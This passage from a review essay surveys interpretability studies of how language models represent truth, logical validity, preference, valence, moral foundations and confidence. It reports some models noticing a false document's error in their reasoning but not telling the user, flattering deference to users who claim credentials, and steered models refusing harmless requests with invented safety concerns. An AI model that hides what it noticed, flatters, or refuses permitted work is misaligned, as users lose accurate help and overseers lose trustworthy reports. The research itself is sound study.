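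A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth just fails to find the general one. But a probe can also build a general direction out of specific ones. Suppose true and false facts differ only along a direction u₁, while honest and flattering answers differ only along a perpendicular direction u₂. A probe with the weights

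w = u₁ + u₂

sorts both sets perfectly, even though the model has nothing that represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

Their steering experiment supports it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it assigned to the correct answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93. The general direction can be decoded, but there is no sign that the model relies on it to answer factual questions. Part of the decrease may come from the flattery data used to find the general direction, because steering along the direction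 specific to flattering lies lowered the ratio even more.

Post-training seems to change how models represent flattering lies relative to other falsehoods. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the post-trained versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why post-trained models flatter more, but a before-and-after comparison can't show which change caused the other.

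The flattering answers may also not be lies. The users in these prompts claim credentials such as a PhD in mathematics. A model could accept such a user's answer, as the small DeepSeek model did with the board-certified physician, and represent it as correct. A truth probe should not flag the answer in that case. If so, post-training may have made models more deferential rather than more likely to state what they represent as false.

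### Task, context and role-play

If a model has a general direction for truth, that direction should work however the model arrives at the answer. To test this, Poulis and colleagues varied how much work a statement takes to check. Some of their statements concern a single city, while others give the number of cities in a list that are in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the first probe had missed information that was present. Probes trained on two-step sums also did poorly on three-step ones. So in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, a probe that works on one task may fail on a harder one. The tasks could still share a direction that a probe trained on a single task failed to find.

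The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Still, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUC of 0.96 on the simpler city statements, and 1.0 when the prompts included a question. Sums and city statements share few words, so the probe had not just learned which words go with true statements.

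Adding a document to the prompt also changes the activations. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without the document. The angle was nearly 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle ones. Documents that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the vector more than documents that agreed with it.

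However, these vectors may not represent truth. The researchers told the model to support the statement in one run and refute it in another, then subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors but leave the angle between them unchanged. The measurements therefore show that context changes how the model's activations differ between supporting and refuting a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

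Role-play allows a cleaner test because it separates what a model says from what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The table shows how much three kinds of training raised the scores of certain falsehoods, and how often the model maintained such claims when challenged.

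| Training | Falsehoods tested | Rise in probe score | Model stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | Beliefs of the character's era | 0.05 | 14% |
| Intensive character training | Beliefs of the character's era | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful medical advice | Denial or praise of historical atrocities* | 0.28 | 56% |

*\*The 56% also covers other kinds of falsehood.*

Training on the harmful advice had made the model broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model trained on example answers took on its character in 98% of identity checks, yet its truth scores hardly changed. This rules out that the probe just detects what the model is about to output. The results also show that training can change what a model represents as true, and not only its output.

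The probe may not measure truth alone, though. After the model was trained on example answers, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43, almost halfway from false to true, but that was only 0.05 higher than before training. They probably scored high from the start because they are plausible, unlike most of the false statements used to fit the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to coherence or likelihood.

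### Plausible events and plausible documents

"Plausible" can describe a likely sequence of words or a likely event. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these senses using four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in model activations between matched sentences.

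In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.

The directions also help predict human judgments. The researchers fitted two formulas to predict how many people would call an event possible, one using the sentence's position along three directions in Gemma-2-9B and the other using the sentence's probability. They left each event out when fitting the formulas used to predict it.

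| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The first formula had an advantage because it had three inputs and the second had only one. But three random directions did worse than the chosen ones, so the number of inputs doesn't explain the result. The model encodes whether an event could happen, which is different from how likely the sentence is. A critic who says that models track only plausibility therefore has to specify whether that means the plausibility of events or the likelihood of sentences. Tracking the plausibility of events already takes some knowledge of the world.

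Plausibility also affects what models do with false documents. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers then gave the five models tasks based on these documents, such as drafting a leaflet.

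The models flagged the conflict almost every time when the document was implausible but only about a quarter of the time when it was highly plausible. The share of tasks they carried out rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, mostly because Claude Sonnet 5 stopped refusing.

The same five models gave the plausibility ratings. They rate a document as plausible partly because they don't notice its error, so some of this relationship is built in. The models could also have been persuaded by the document, or they could have noticed the error and not mentioned it. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with downloadable weights mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so they sometimes noticed the error without telling the user.

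### Belief bias

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether the conclusion is believable makes no difference. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give this example:

1. All canines are cats.
2. All canines are dogs.
3. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then any canine is both, so at least one dog is a cat. This argument is valid provided that canines exist, and its conclusion is false only because the first premise, that all canines are cats, is false.

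An invalid argument can also seem valid when its conclusion is plausible. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: all students read, some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. The flaw is easy to see if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", since the same form then leads to the conclusion that some students are professors.

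People often judge such arguments by whether the conclusion is believable, a tendency called belief bias. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. According to *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, people are more likely to accept such invalid arguments than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

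Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes one theory in which people accept believable conclusions and check only unbelievable ones. In another theory, people reason first and fall back on belief when the premises allow the conclusion but don't guarantee it.

The bias can be sensible outside a logic test. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false, so a reader is right to reject the conclusion that some dogs are cats and would be wrong only to call the argument invalid. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that criticizing models for this bias may be unfair, since everyday reasoning also draws tentative conclusions from limited information.

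Lampinen and colleagues gave the same new arguments to people and to models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both were biased, and the arguments that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too, even among arguments of the same type. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found the bias in most of the models it tested.

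Bertolazzi and colleagues measured it with 1,280 arguments. The table shows how often two of the models they tested answered "valid", either directly or after a chain of thought.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
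| Invalid, believable | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

When they answer directly, both models can still tell valid from invalid arguments, whether or not the conclusion is believable. A believable conclusion mostly makes them more likely to answer "valid", which in signal detection terms is largely a shift in criterion.

People, like most of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, err mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When Qwen3-14B answers directly, it rarely makes this mistake, but it rejects 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

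### Do models confuse validity with plausibility?

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked in the models' activations for the source of the bias. They computed a validity direction from arguments that a model had called valid or invalid, and a plausibility direction from statements that it had called true or false. The similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two models above, the validity and plausibility directions had average similarities of about 0.5 to 0.64. For two unrelated distinctions, one of which was harmful versus harmless, the similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

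The plausibility direction can also change a model's verdicts on validity, and the validity direction can change its verdicts on plausibility. Adding the plausibility direction in certain late layers turned most "invalid" verdicts into "valid" ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. Across ten models and several prompts, the bias tended to be stronger when the two directions were more similar.

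The two directions may overlap because both encode an approving answer that the model is about to give, and not because the model confuses the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, the researchers sorted the activations by the model's own answers and recorded them just before each answer, and steering worked only in late layers. The control distinctions don't rule out this explanation, because "harmless" isn't an approving answer in the same way. If the model had to answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings changed from prompt to prompt, approving words could no longer explain an overlap.

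Overlap alone also doesn't easily explain the effect of reasoning. Writing out a chain of thought greatly reduced the bias, but the directions remained about as similar as before. The overlap may allow bias when the model answers immediately, while the written steps give it a better basis for the answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by steering, adding the average difference between activations on the validity task and on the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut their measure of bias from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%. The second figure is identical to the model's accuracy with a chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

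Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models link the two concepts because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model that learned from such text would seldom need to distinguish an argument's validity from the truth of its conclusion. The researchers have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, training on valid arguments with false premises should weaken both the bias and the overlap.

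## How models represent value, preference and moral wrongness

"True" and "valid" both express approval, so part of what looks like a representation of truth in a language model could be a more general representation of goodness. To find out, researchers first need to know what a representation of goodness would look like.

A model can represent an ice cream as cold or as good. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish descriptive representations, which encode what a thing is like, from evaluative representations, which encode how favorable it is to the model in its current context. They are easy to confuse because descriptions predict evaluations. Chatbots usually refuse to help build weapons, so a probe that detected only the topic of weapons would also predict many refusals. To tell them apart, researchers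 have to change the evaluation while the thing stays the same, as when someone gets a toothache and the same cold ice cream is no longer good to them.

### From choices to utilities

Before looking for value in a model's activations, researchers need a measure of how much the model values something. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gets one by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers ask about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome.

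They then fit a Thurstone model, a standard psychological account of inconsistent comparisons. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², because the utility fluctuates from one comparison to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x in Φ(1) = 84% of comparisons. If the variances added up to 4, the same gap would give only Φ(0.5) = 69%.

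The fitted utilities also predict comparisons the model has not made. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and each outcome has a variance of 0.5. A's utility is then 2 higher than C's, so A should beat C 98% of the time. If the model usually chose C over A, its preferences would form a cycle, which no set of utilities can reproduce. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that cycles were rarer in larger models, and below 1% in the largest.

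*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must choose by printing one token, its choice probabilities can always be written exactly in terms of utilities. The scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities act as the utilities for that one question, even if the model is choosing arbitrarily. Evidence of real preferences therefore has to come from many comparisons that one set of utilities can explain.

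Even coherent preferences may not motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. Blind LLM judges compared texts written for outcomes the model ranked high with texts written for outcomes it ranked low. They preferred the texts for high-ranked outcomes in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is no better than chance.

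The models could have done better. When the prompt urged them to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, although those texts were also longer, and LLM judges tend to favor longer texts. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no cause.

These results are evidence against treating the utilities as motives, but the choices could still be judgments. Someone can think that a well would do more good in one village than in another and still write equally good grant proposals for both. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the options were all lives saved and differed mainly in whose lives they were. A model could likewise rank these options without writing worse essays for the lower-ranked group.

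### Testing for an evaluative representation

Gilg and colleagues had models choose between tasks they could carry out, such as solving a math problem or writing a story, and fitted utilities to the choices. The 6,000 tasks included harmful requests. They trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt, and called the direction it learned the preference vector. They counted the vector as evaluative only if it predicted the model's choices, responded to changes in the model's preferences, and changed the model's choices when used for steering.

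On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the fitted utilities, at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe didn't just learn which topics each model prefers.

The first probe could still have relied on other descriptive features of the tasks. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into vectors summarizing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well, especially on new topics. The comparison suggests that the models' activations contain something beyond task content, but Gemma's and Qwen's activations may simply capture that content more fully than the smaller encoder's output does.

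Changing the persona, the character a model plays, gives a better test because the task can stay the same. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that carried out each request. They then measured how much higher the probe scored the harmful version than the harmless one, first with Gemma in its usual assistant persona and then with Gemma prompted to play an evil character.

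| Probe trained on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations rated the harmful versions higher, while the text encoder still rated them lower. Playing a character isn't enough to cause this reversal, since the probe still rated the harmful versions lower, though by a smaller margin, when Gemma played an AI that believes it has feelings.

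This is good but narrow evidence of evaluation. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the supplied answer. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. The text encoder's ratings of true and false statements also reversed under a prompt to lie, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that a representation is evaluative.

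The results for smaller changes of preference hold in both models. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed only one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by a subject or bored by it. They compared how much this changed the probe's scores for 50 tasks. The score for the task on that subject changed most in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions of the sentence mention the subject, so a probe that only matched topics should score the task about the same with either version.

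Steering produced the strongest result. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered strongly against it, and about 99% of the time when steered equally strongly toward it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Qwen showed no comparable response, so only Gemma clearly passed all three tests.

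Intervening on the preference vector changes Gemma's choices, but this doesn't establish that Gemma uses the vector when nobody intervenes. Other directions, perpendicular to this one, predict the same preferences.

It is also unclear what kind of goodness the vector encodes. When the researchers steered Gemma in the negative direction during ordinary conversation, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. Positive steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, though strong positive steering also made it refuse some tasks as beneath it. The vector seems to encode whether a task is worth doing more than an assessment of quality. An examiner can give top marks to an essay she would have hated to write, and an LLM judge likewise needs to represent how well an answer meets the rubric separately from any preference of its own.

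### Whose preferences are they?

If a prompt can reverse what a model prefers, the preferences may belong to the character it is playing. A probe trained on the assistant's preferences, applied to the model's activations while it played the evil persona, predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. The assistant's own utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, which suggests that the probe had learned more than what the assistant likes. For every persona tested, the probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the assistant's utilities did.

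The preference vector seems to partly encode what is good from the current character's point of view. Steering with this vector controlled the choices of all six personas tested, which supports this reading. In open conversation, steering in the positive direction made the evil persona more evil but did not make the assistant evil. However, the assistant's probe has a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, so it accounts for only about 6% of their variation.

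The vector's response to true and false statements also depends on the character the model is playing. The researchers trained the probe only on task choices, but in Gemma it scored true statements much higher than false ones (Cohen's d = 1.9). When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the difference reversed (d = −1.84). A representation of truth should stay the same when a character lies, as the truth probe mostly did in the role-playing experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues. The preference vector instead seems to encode whether the character welcomes a true statement.

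One could object that the model is only predicting what its character would prefer, as an actor can work out what a miser would want without wanting money. The actor has other preferences, and some people suspect that a single agent with its own preferences likewise underlies all of a model's personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all personas, which such an agent might produce, and found no clear sign of them. The objection also applies to the assistant's preferences, because the assistant is itself a character, the one that post-training makes the default.

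A model's different characters don't always share the same representation of preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the assistant also worked on characters that developers had trained into the model's weights. But in Qwen, probes barely transferred in either direction between the assistant and a version trained to be a sadist. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model's preferences should therefore check that it still works when the model changes character.

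### Acting on a hidden state

Gilg and colleagues steered models while the models were reading their options. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a state induced by steering can affect a choice after the steering stops. Valence is the psychological term for how good or bad a state is. To find a valence direction, they averaged a model's activations for first-person passages about pleasant states, such as relief and contentment, and subtracted the average for passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness. They also removed directions along which activations for neutral text vary strongly.

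The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered it along the valence direction during its visits to one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Animal researchers use a similar method when they give an animal a drug in one chamber and later observe whether it returns.

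More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it could have been relying on its own descriptions. Under negative steering, one model wrote about terrifying silence and menacing shadows, which could have led it to choose another zone. In a second experiment, the model therefore wrote every passage without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it reprocessed the finished passages about one zone. The text was identical in all conditions, and only the key-value cache differed. This cache stores results computed at earlier tokens, which attention uses when the model continues.

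To measure the effect on choice, they used the margin

m = log p_S − log p_U,

where p_S and p_U are the probabilities of naming the steered and the unsteered zone. A positive margin means that the model favors the steered zone. Positive steering raised the margin and negative steering lowered it, with larger effects at higher strengths. The effect was robust in five of seven models. Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues could steer so well, was one of the two exceptions.

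Three checks support the result. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five models, so steering hadn't just made one zone's name more likely to appear. Most models could also still accurately repeat the first passage about a zone, which suggests that steering hadn't just corrupted their record of what they had written.

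However, the state doesn't seem to be specific to the model. The researchers rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it processed her visits. In the three models they tested, this changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08). It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence becomes mainly a property of the zone.

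### Where the link between valence and choice comes from

The effect of hidden valence on choice develops mostly during post-training. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, still small after supervised fine-tuning, and close to its final size after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The valence direction hardly changed across these stages, so preference training seems to connect an existing representation to the model's choices.

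*The Value Axis* (2026) provides related evidence using a different internal direction, along which correct code has a higher value than corrupted code. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models to pick a certain word over three or four random alternatives. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value along this direction rose from 21%, about chance, to 36%, although the training objective did not refer to the direction. The effect was limited, since another word still had the highest value in most trials.

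Hidden valence may have had no effect in the OLMo base model simply because the model did not treat the final question as a choice. Base models are poor at following instructions, and this one also responded little to the visible descriptions of the zones. To test this explanation, researchers could give the base model several example conversations that end in sensible choices, then check whether hidden valence still has no effect.

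Berg and Kaiser also let the final version of OLMo-2-32B control its own steering. They told it about an unexplained "adjustment" and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and 7% for random directions. It used the first tool to apply positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in which it used that tool when no steering had been imposed.

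This resembles escape from an unpleasant state, but the model could also see what it had written. Someone who saw a program start to produce gloomy text might press "reset" without feeling gloomy. The researchers didn't separate the effect of hidden valence from that of visible text, and they tested only one model.

The experiments show that a model can carry a positive or negative state forward without any trace in the text, and that the state can change what it chooses. They don't settle whether anything matters to the model in the sense that Smith thought judgment required. Maya's visits counted about as much as the model's own, the model didn't pursue positive states, and the choices were between meaningless labels. Berg and Kaiser say that their results don't establish that the model experiences anything, and that probably no behavioral result does.

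### Feeling in human evaluation

People also often use their feelings as information about what they are judging, such as how much they like something. This works well only when the thing itself caused the feeling. In one study, people rated their lives as better on sunny days than on rainy ones. When researchers led them to attribute a bad mood to an irrelevant source, the mood no longer lowered their ratings.

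The zone experiment has the same structure as the study of weather and mood. The steering had nothing to do with the zones, yet the models treated its effects as information about them. In a follow-up, researchers could tell the model that an outside adjustment had affected its visits to one zone. If the model then discounted the effect, as people did with their bad moods, the parallel would be closer. It would still be limited to how the state affects judgment. Human feelings also involve bodily arousal, partly through stress hormones, which makes evaluations more extreme. A transformer has no counterpart to this arousal.

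### Directions for moral concerns

Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, also holds that moral judgments begin with fast intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that reasoning usually follows. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five foundations in seven base models and the post-trained version of each.

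For each moral foundation, researchers took the average activations for scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. All five directions separated the posts better than chance in all seven base models, although the weakest did so only slightly (every AUC was above 0.55). So models represent moral distinctions before post-training. Post-training changed these directions differently in different models. For example, it strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

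The directions also influence answers. When the researchers steered models along them, agreement with the matching items on a moral questionnaire changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The researchers chose the layer for each combination by how well the answers responded to steering, so some of this regularity comes from the selection.

These directions may be mostly descriptive. Kicking a dog and disobeying an officer raise different moral concerns, and a direction can encode that difference without encoding that either act is wrong. Researchers could check this with the test that Gilg and colleagues applied to preferences. They would keep the concern the same and vary the verdict, for instance by comparing a soldier who betrays his unit with one who stands by it. A direction for the topic of loyalty should respond similarly to both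 soldiers, while a direction for wrongness should respond differently. The questionnaire results suggest that the directions somewhat influence what the model endorses, but making loyalty more prominent might be enough to raise agreement with statements that favor it.

For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about how morality is organized. Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce all wrongs to harm. But a model would probably also have separate directions for football, cooking and tax law. Even if every wrong were a form of harm, people would still describe cruelty and disobedience in different words, and a model could learn to tell the two apart from the wording alone.

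### A moral asymmetry that appears after fine-tuning

The Knobe effect is a better-defined case of moral evaluation affecting a verdict. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, even when the person who caused it was equally indifferent to it in both cases. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested language models for this effect with 80 scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentionally the person had caused the outcome on a scale from 0 to 10.

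| Judge | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures are only a rough guide, because they come from an earlier study in which 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios. The base and fine-tuned models clearly differ. Fine-tuning may have introduced the asymmetry, or it may have taught the models to do the rating task and so revealed an asymmetry they already had. A useful control would be to add scenarios in which the person obviously intended the outcome and others in which they obviously didn't. If a base model rates these two kinds similarly too, its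 small Knobe effect is weak evidence about its moral evaluation.

Raimondi and colleagues also claim to have found the layers responsible for the difference between bad and good side effects. They ran each scenario through the base model up to a certain layer, put the resulting residual stream into the fine-tuned model, and let that model finish. At the best layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma.

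This doesn't locate the asymmetry in one layer, because the patch replaces the whole residual stream and so removes everything that fine-tuning changed in the layers up to that point. Other effects of fine-tuning largely disappeared too. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, most of the way back to the base model's 43%. To show that the asymmetry has its own location, researchers would have to replace only the part of the activations that distinguishes bad side effects from good ones.

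### What responds when a model reads a dilemma

The wording of a moral question also affects which parts of a model respond. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 prompts and recorded which neurons (the individual units inside its MLPs) responded most strongly. An automated system had already described what each neuron responds to, and the researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness".

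About 5% of the recorded neurons were ethics-related in every group of prompts. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, but ninth in general dilemmas, policy questions and role-playing scenarios. When the researchers grouped neurons with similar descriptions, the largest group concerned the setting, which was rail transport for the standard trolley problem and the military for a version with a military order.

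A prompt about a train should activate neurons for trains, and a neuron without an ethical label may still contribute to a moral verdict. Dasdan and colleagues are therefore right not to conclude that the model's processing is more about trains than about ethics. The recordings also cover the model's response, so some ethics-related neurons may have responded to moral language that the model had just written.

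The researchers hypothesize that incidental wording might change a verdict by activating features for the setting. They collected one response per prompt for each type of recording and didn't intervene on the activations. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could describe the same moral choice in two settings, find cases where the verdicts differ, and ablate the neurons for the setting. If this removed the difference, but ablating other equally active neurons did not, the setting would have influenced the verdict through the neurons for the setting.

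## How models judge their own answers

After answering a question, a language model can assess its answer, for example by rating its confidence or marking the answer right or wrong. Neuroscientists who study how people do this ask whether confidence is first-order, meaning it is a readout of the same signal that produced the decision, or second-order, meaning it comes from a partly separate evaluation of the decision.

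### Why noticing an error takes a second signal

Suppose a person watches a noisy display and has to say whether the dots are drifting left or right. The person's internal evidence is

d = Δ + ε,

where Δ is the true motion and ε is noise. The person answers "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. If Δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the answer is correct is

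P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|d|)).

When d is 0.5, the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. Weaker evidence lowers the confidence, but never below 50%. A first-order judge can therefore doubt an answer but can't conclude that the other answer was better, because evidence for the other answer would have changed the decision.

A second-order judge also has information from a separate evaluation. If that evaluation gives the same person an independent reading of −1.5, the two readings add up to −1, and confidence in "right" falls to 12%, so the person can notice the mistake. In rapid-choice experiments, people do correct their errors without outside feedback.

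The contrast is less sharp for open questions. A model's most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, so even a first-order judge could report that the answer is probably wrong, though it couldn't prefer a different one. Evidence for second-order confidence therefore has to show that a model's assessment contains information that the answer's probability lacks.

Models have a good first-order signal. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap, d, between a model's scores for two possible answers in simple visual tasks, such as picking the patch with higher contrast. In people and animals, confidence rises with the strength of the evidence on correct trials but falls on errors, because noise rarely overcomes strong evidence, and when it does, d usually ends up only slightly in favor of the wrong answer.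 A model computes the same scores every time it is given the same image, so the researchers varied irrelevant details of the images as a substitute for noise.

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a score gap that rose with contrast when the model was right (a slope of 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (−1.11). The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. The result also does not show what a model bases its confidence on when it states that confidence in words.

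### Where a confidence rating comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B produces stated confidence ratings. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then gave it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This prompt ended in a colon, and the model wrote no chain of thought. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing the model computes at the line break can depend on the request that follows. If the model's confidence is already represented at the line break, the model evaluated the answer before processing the request.

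The researchers first steered the model along the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Steering at the line break moved the ratings up or down, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer. The order of the layers suggests that confidence forms at the line break and later moves to the colon.

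The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to produce a rating. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, although the answer was still missing. Restoring the activation at the next token recovered none.

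Neither experiment shows that the model normally depends on the line break, so the researchers also used mean ablation, replacing the line break's activation with its average over high-confidence and low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings.

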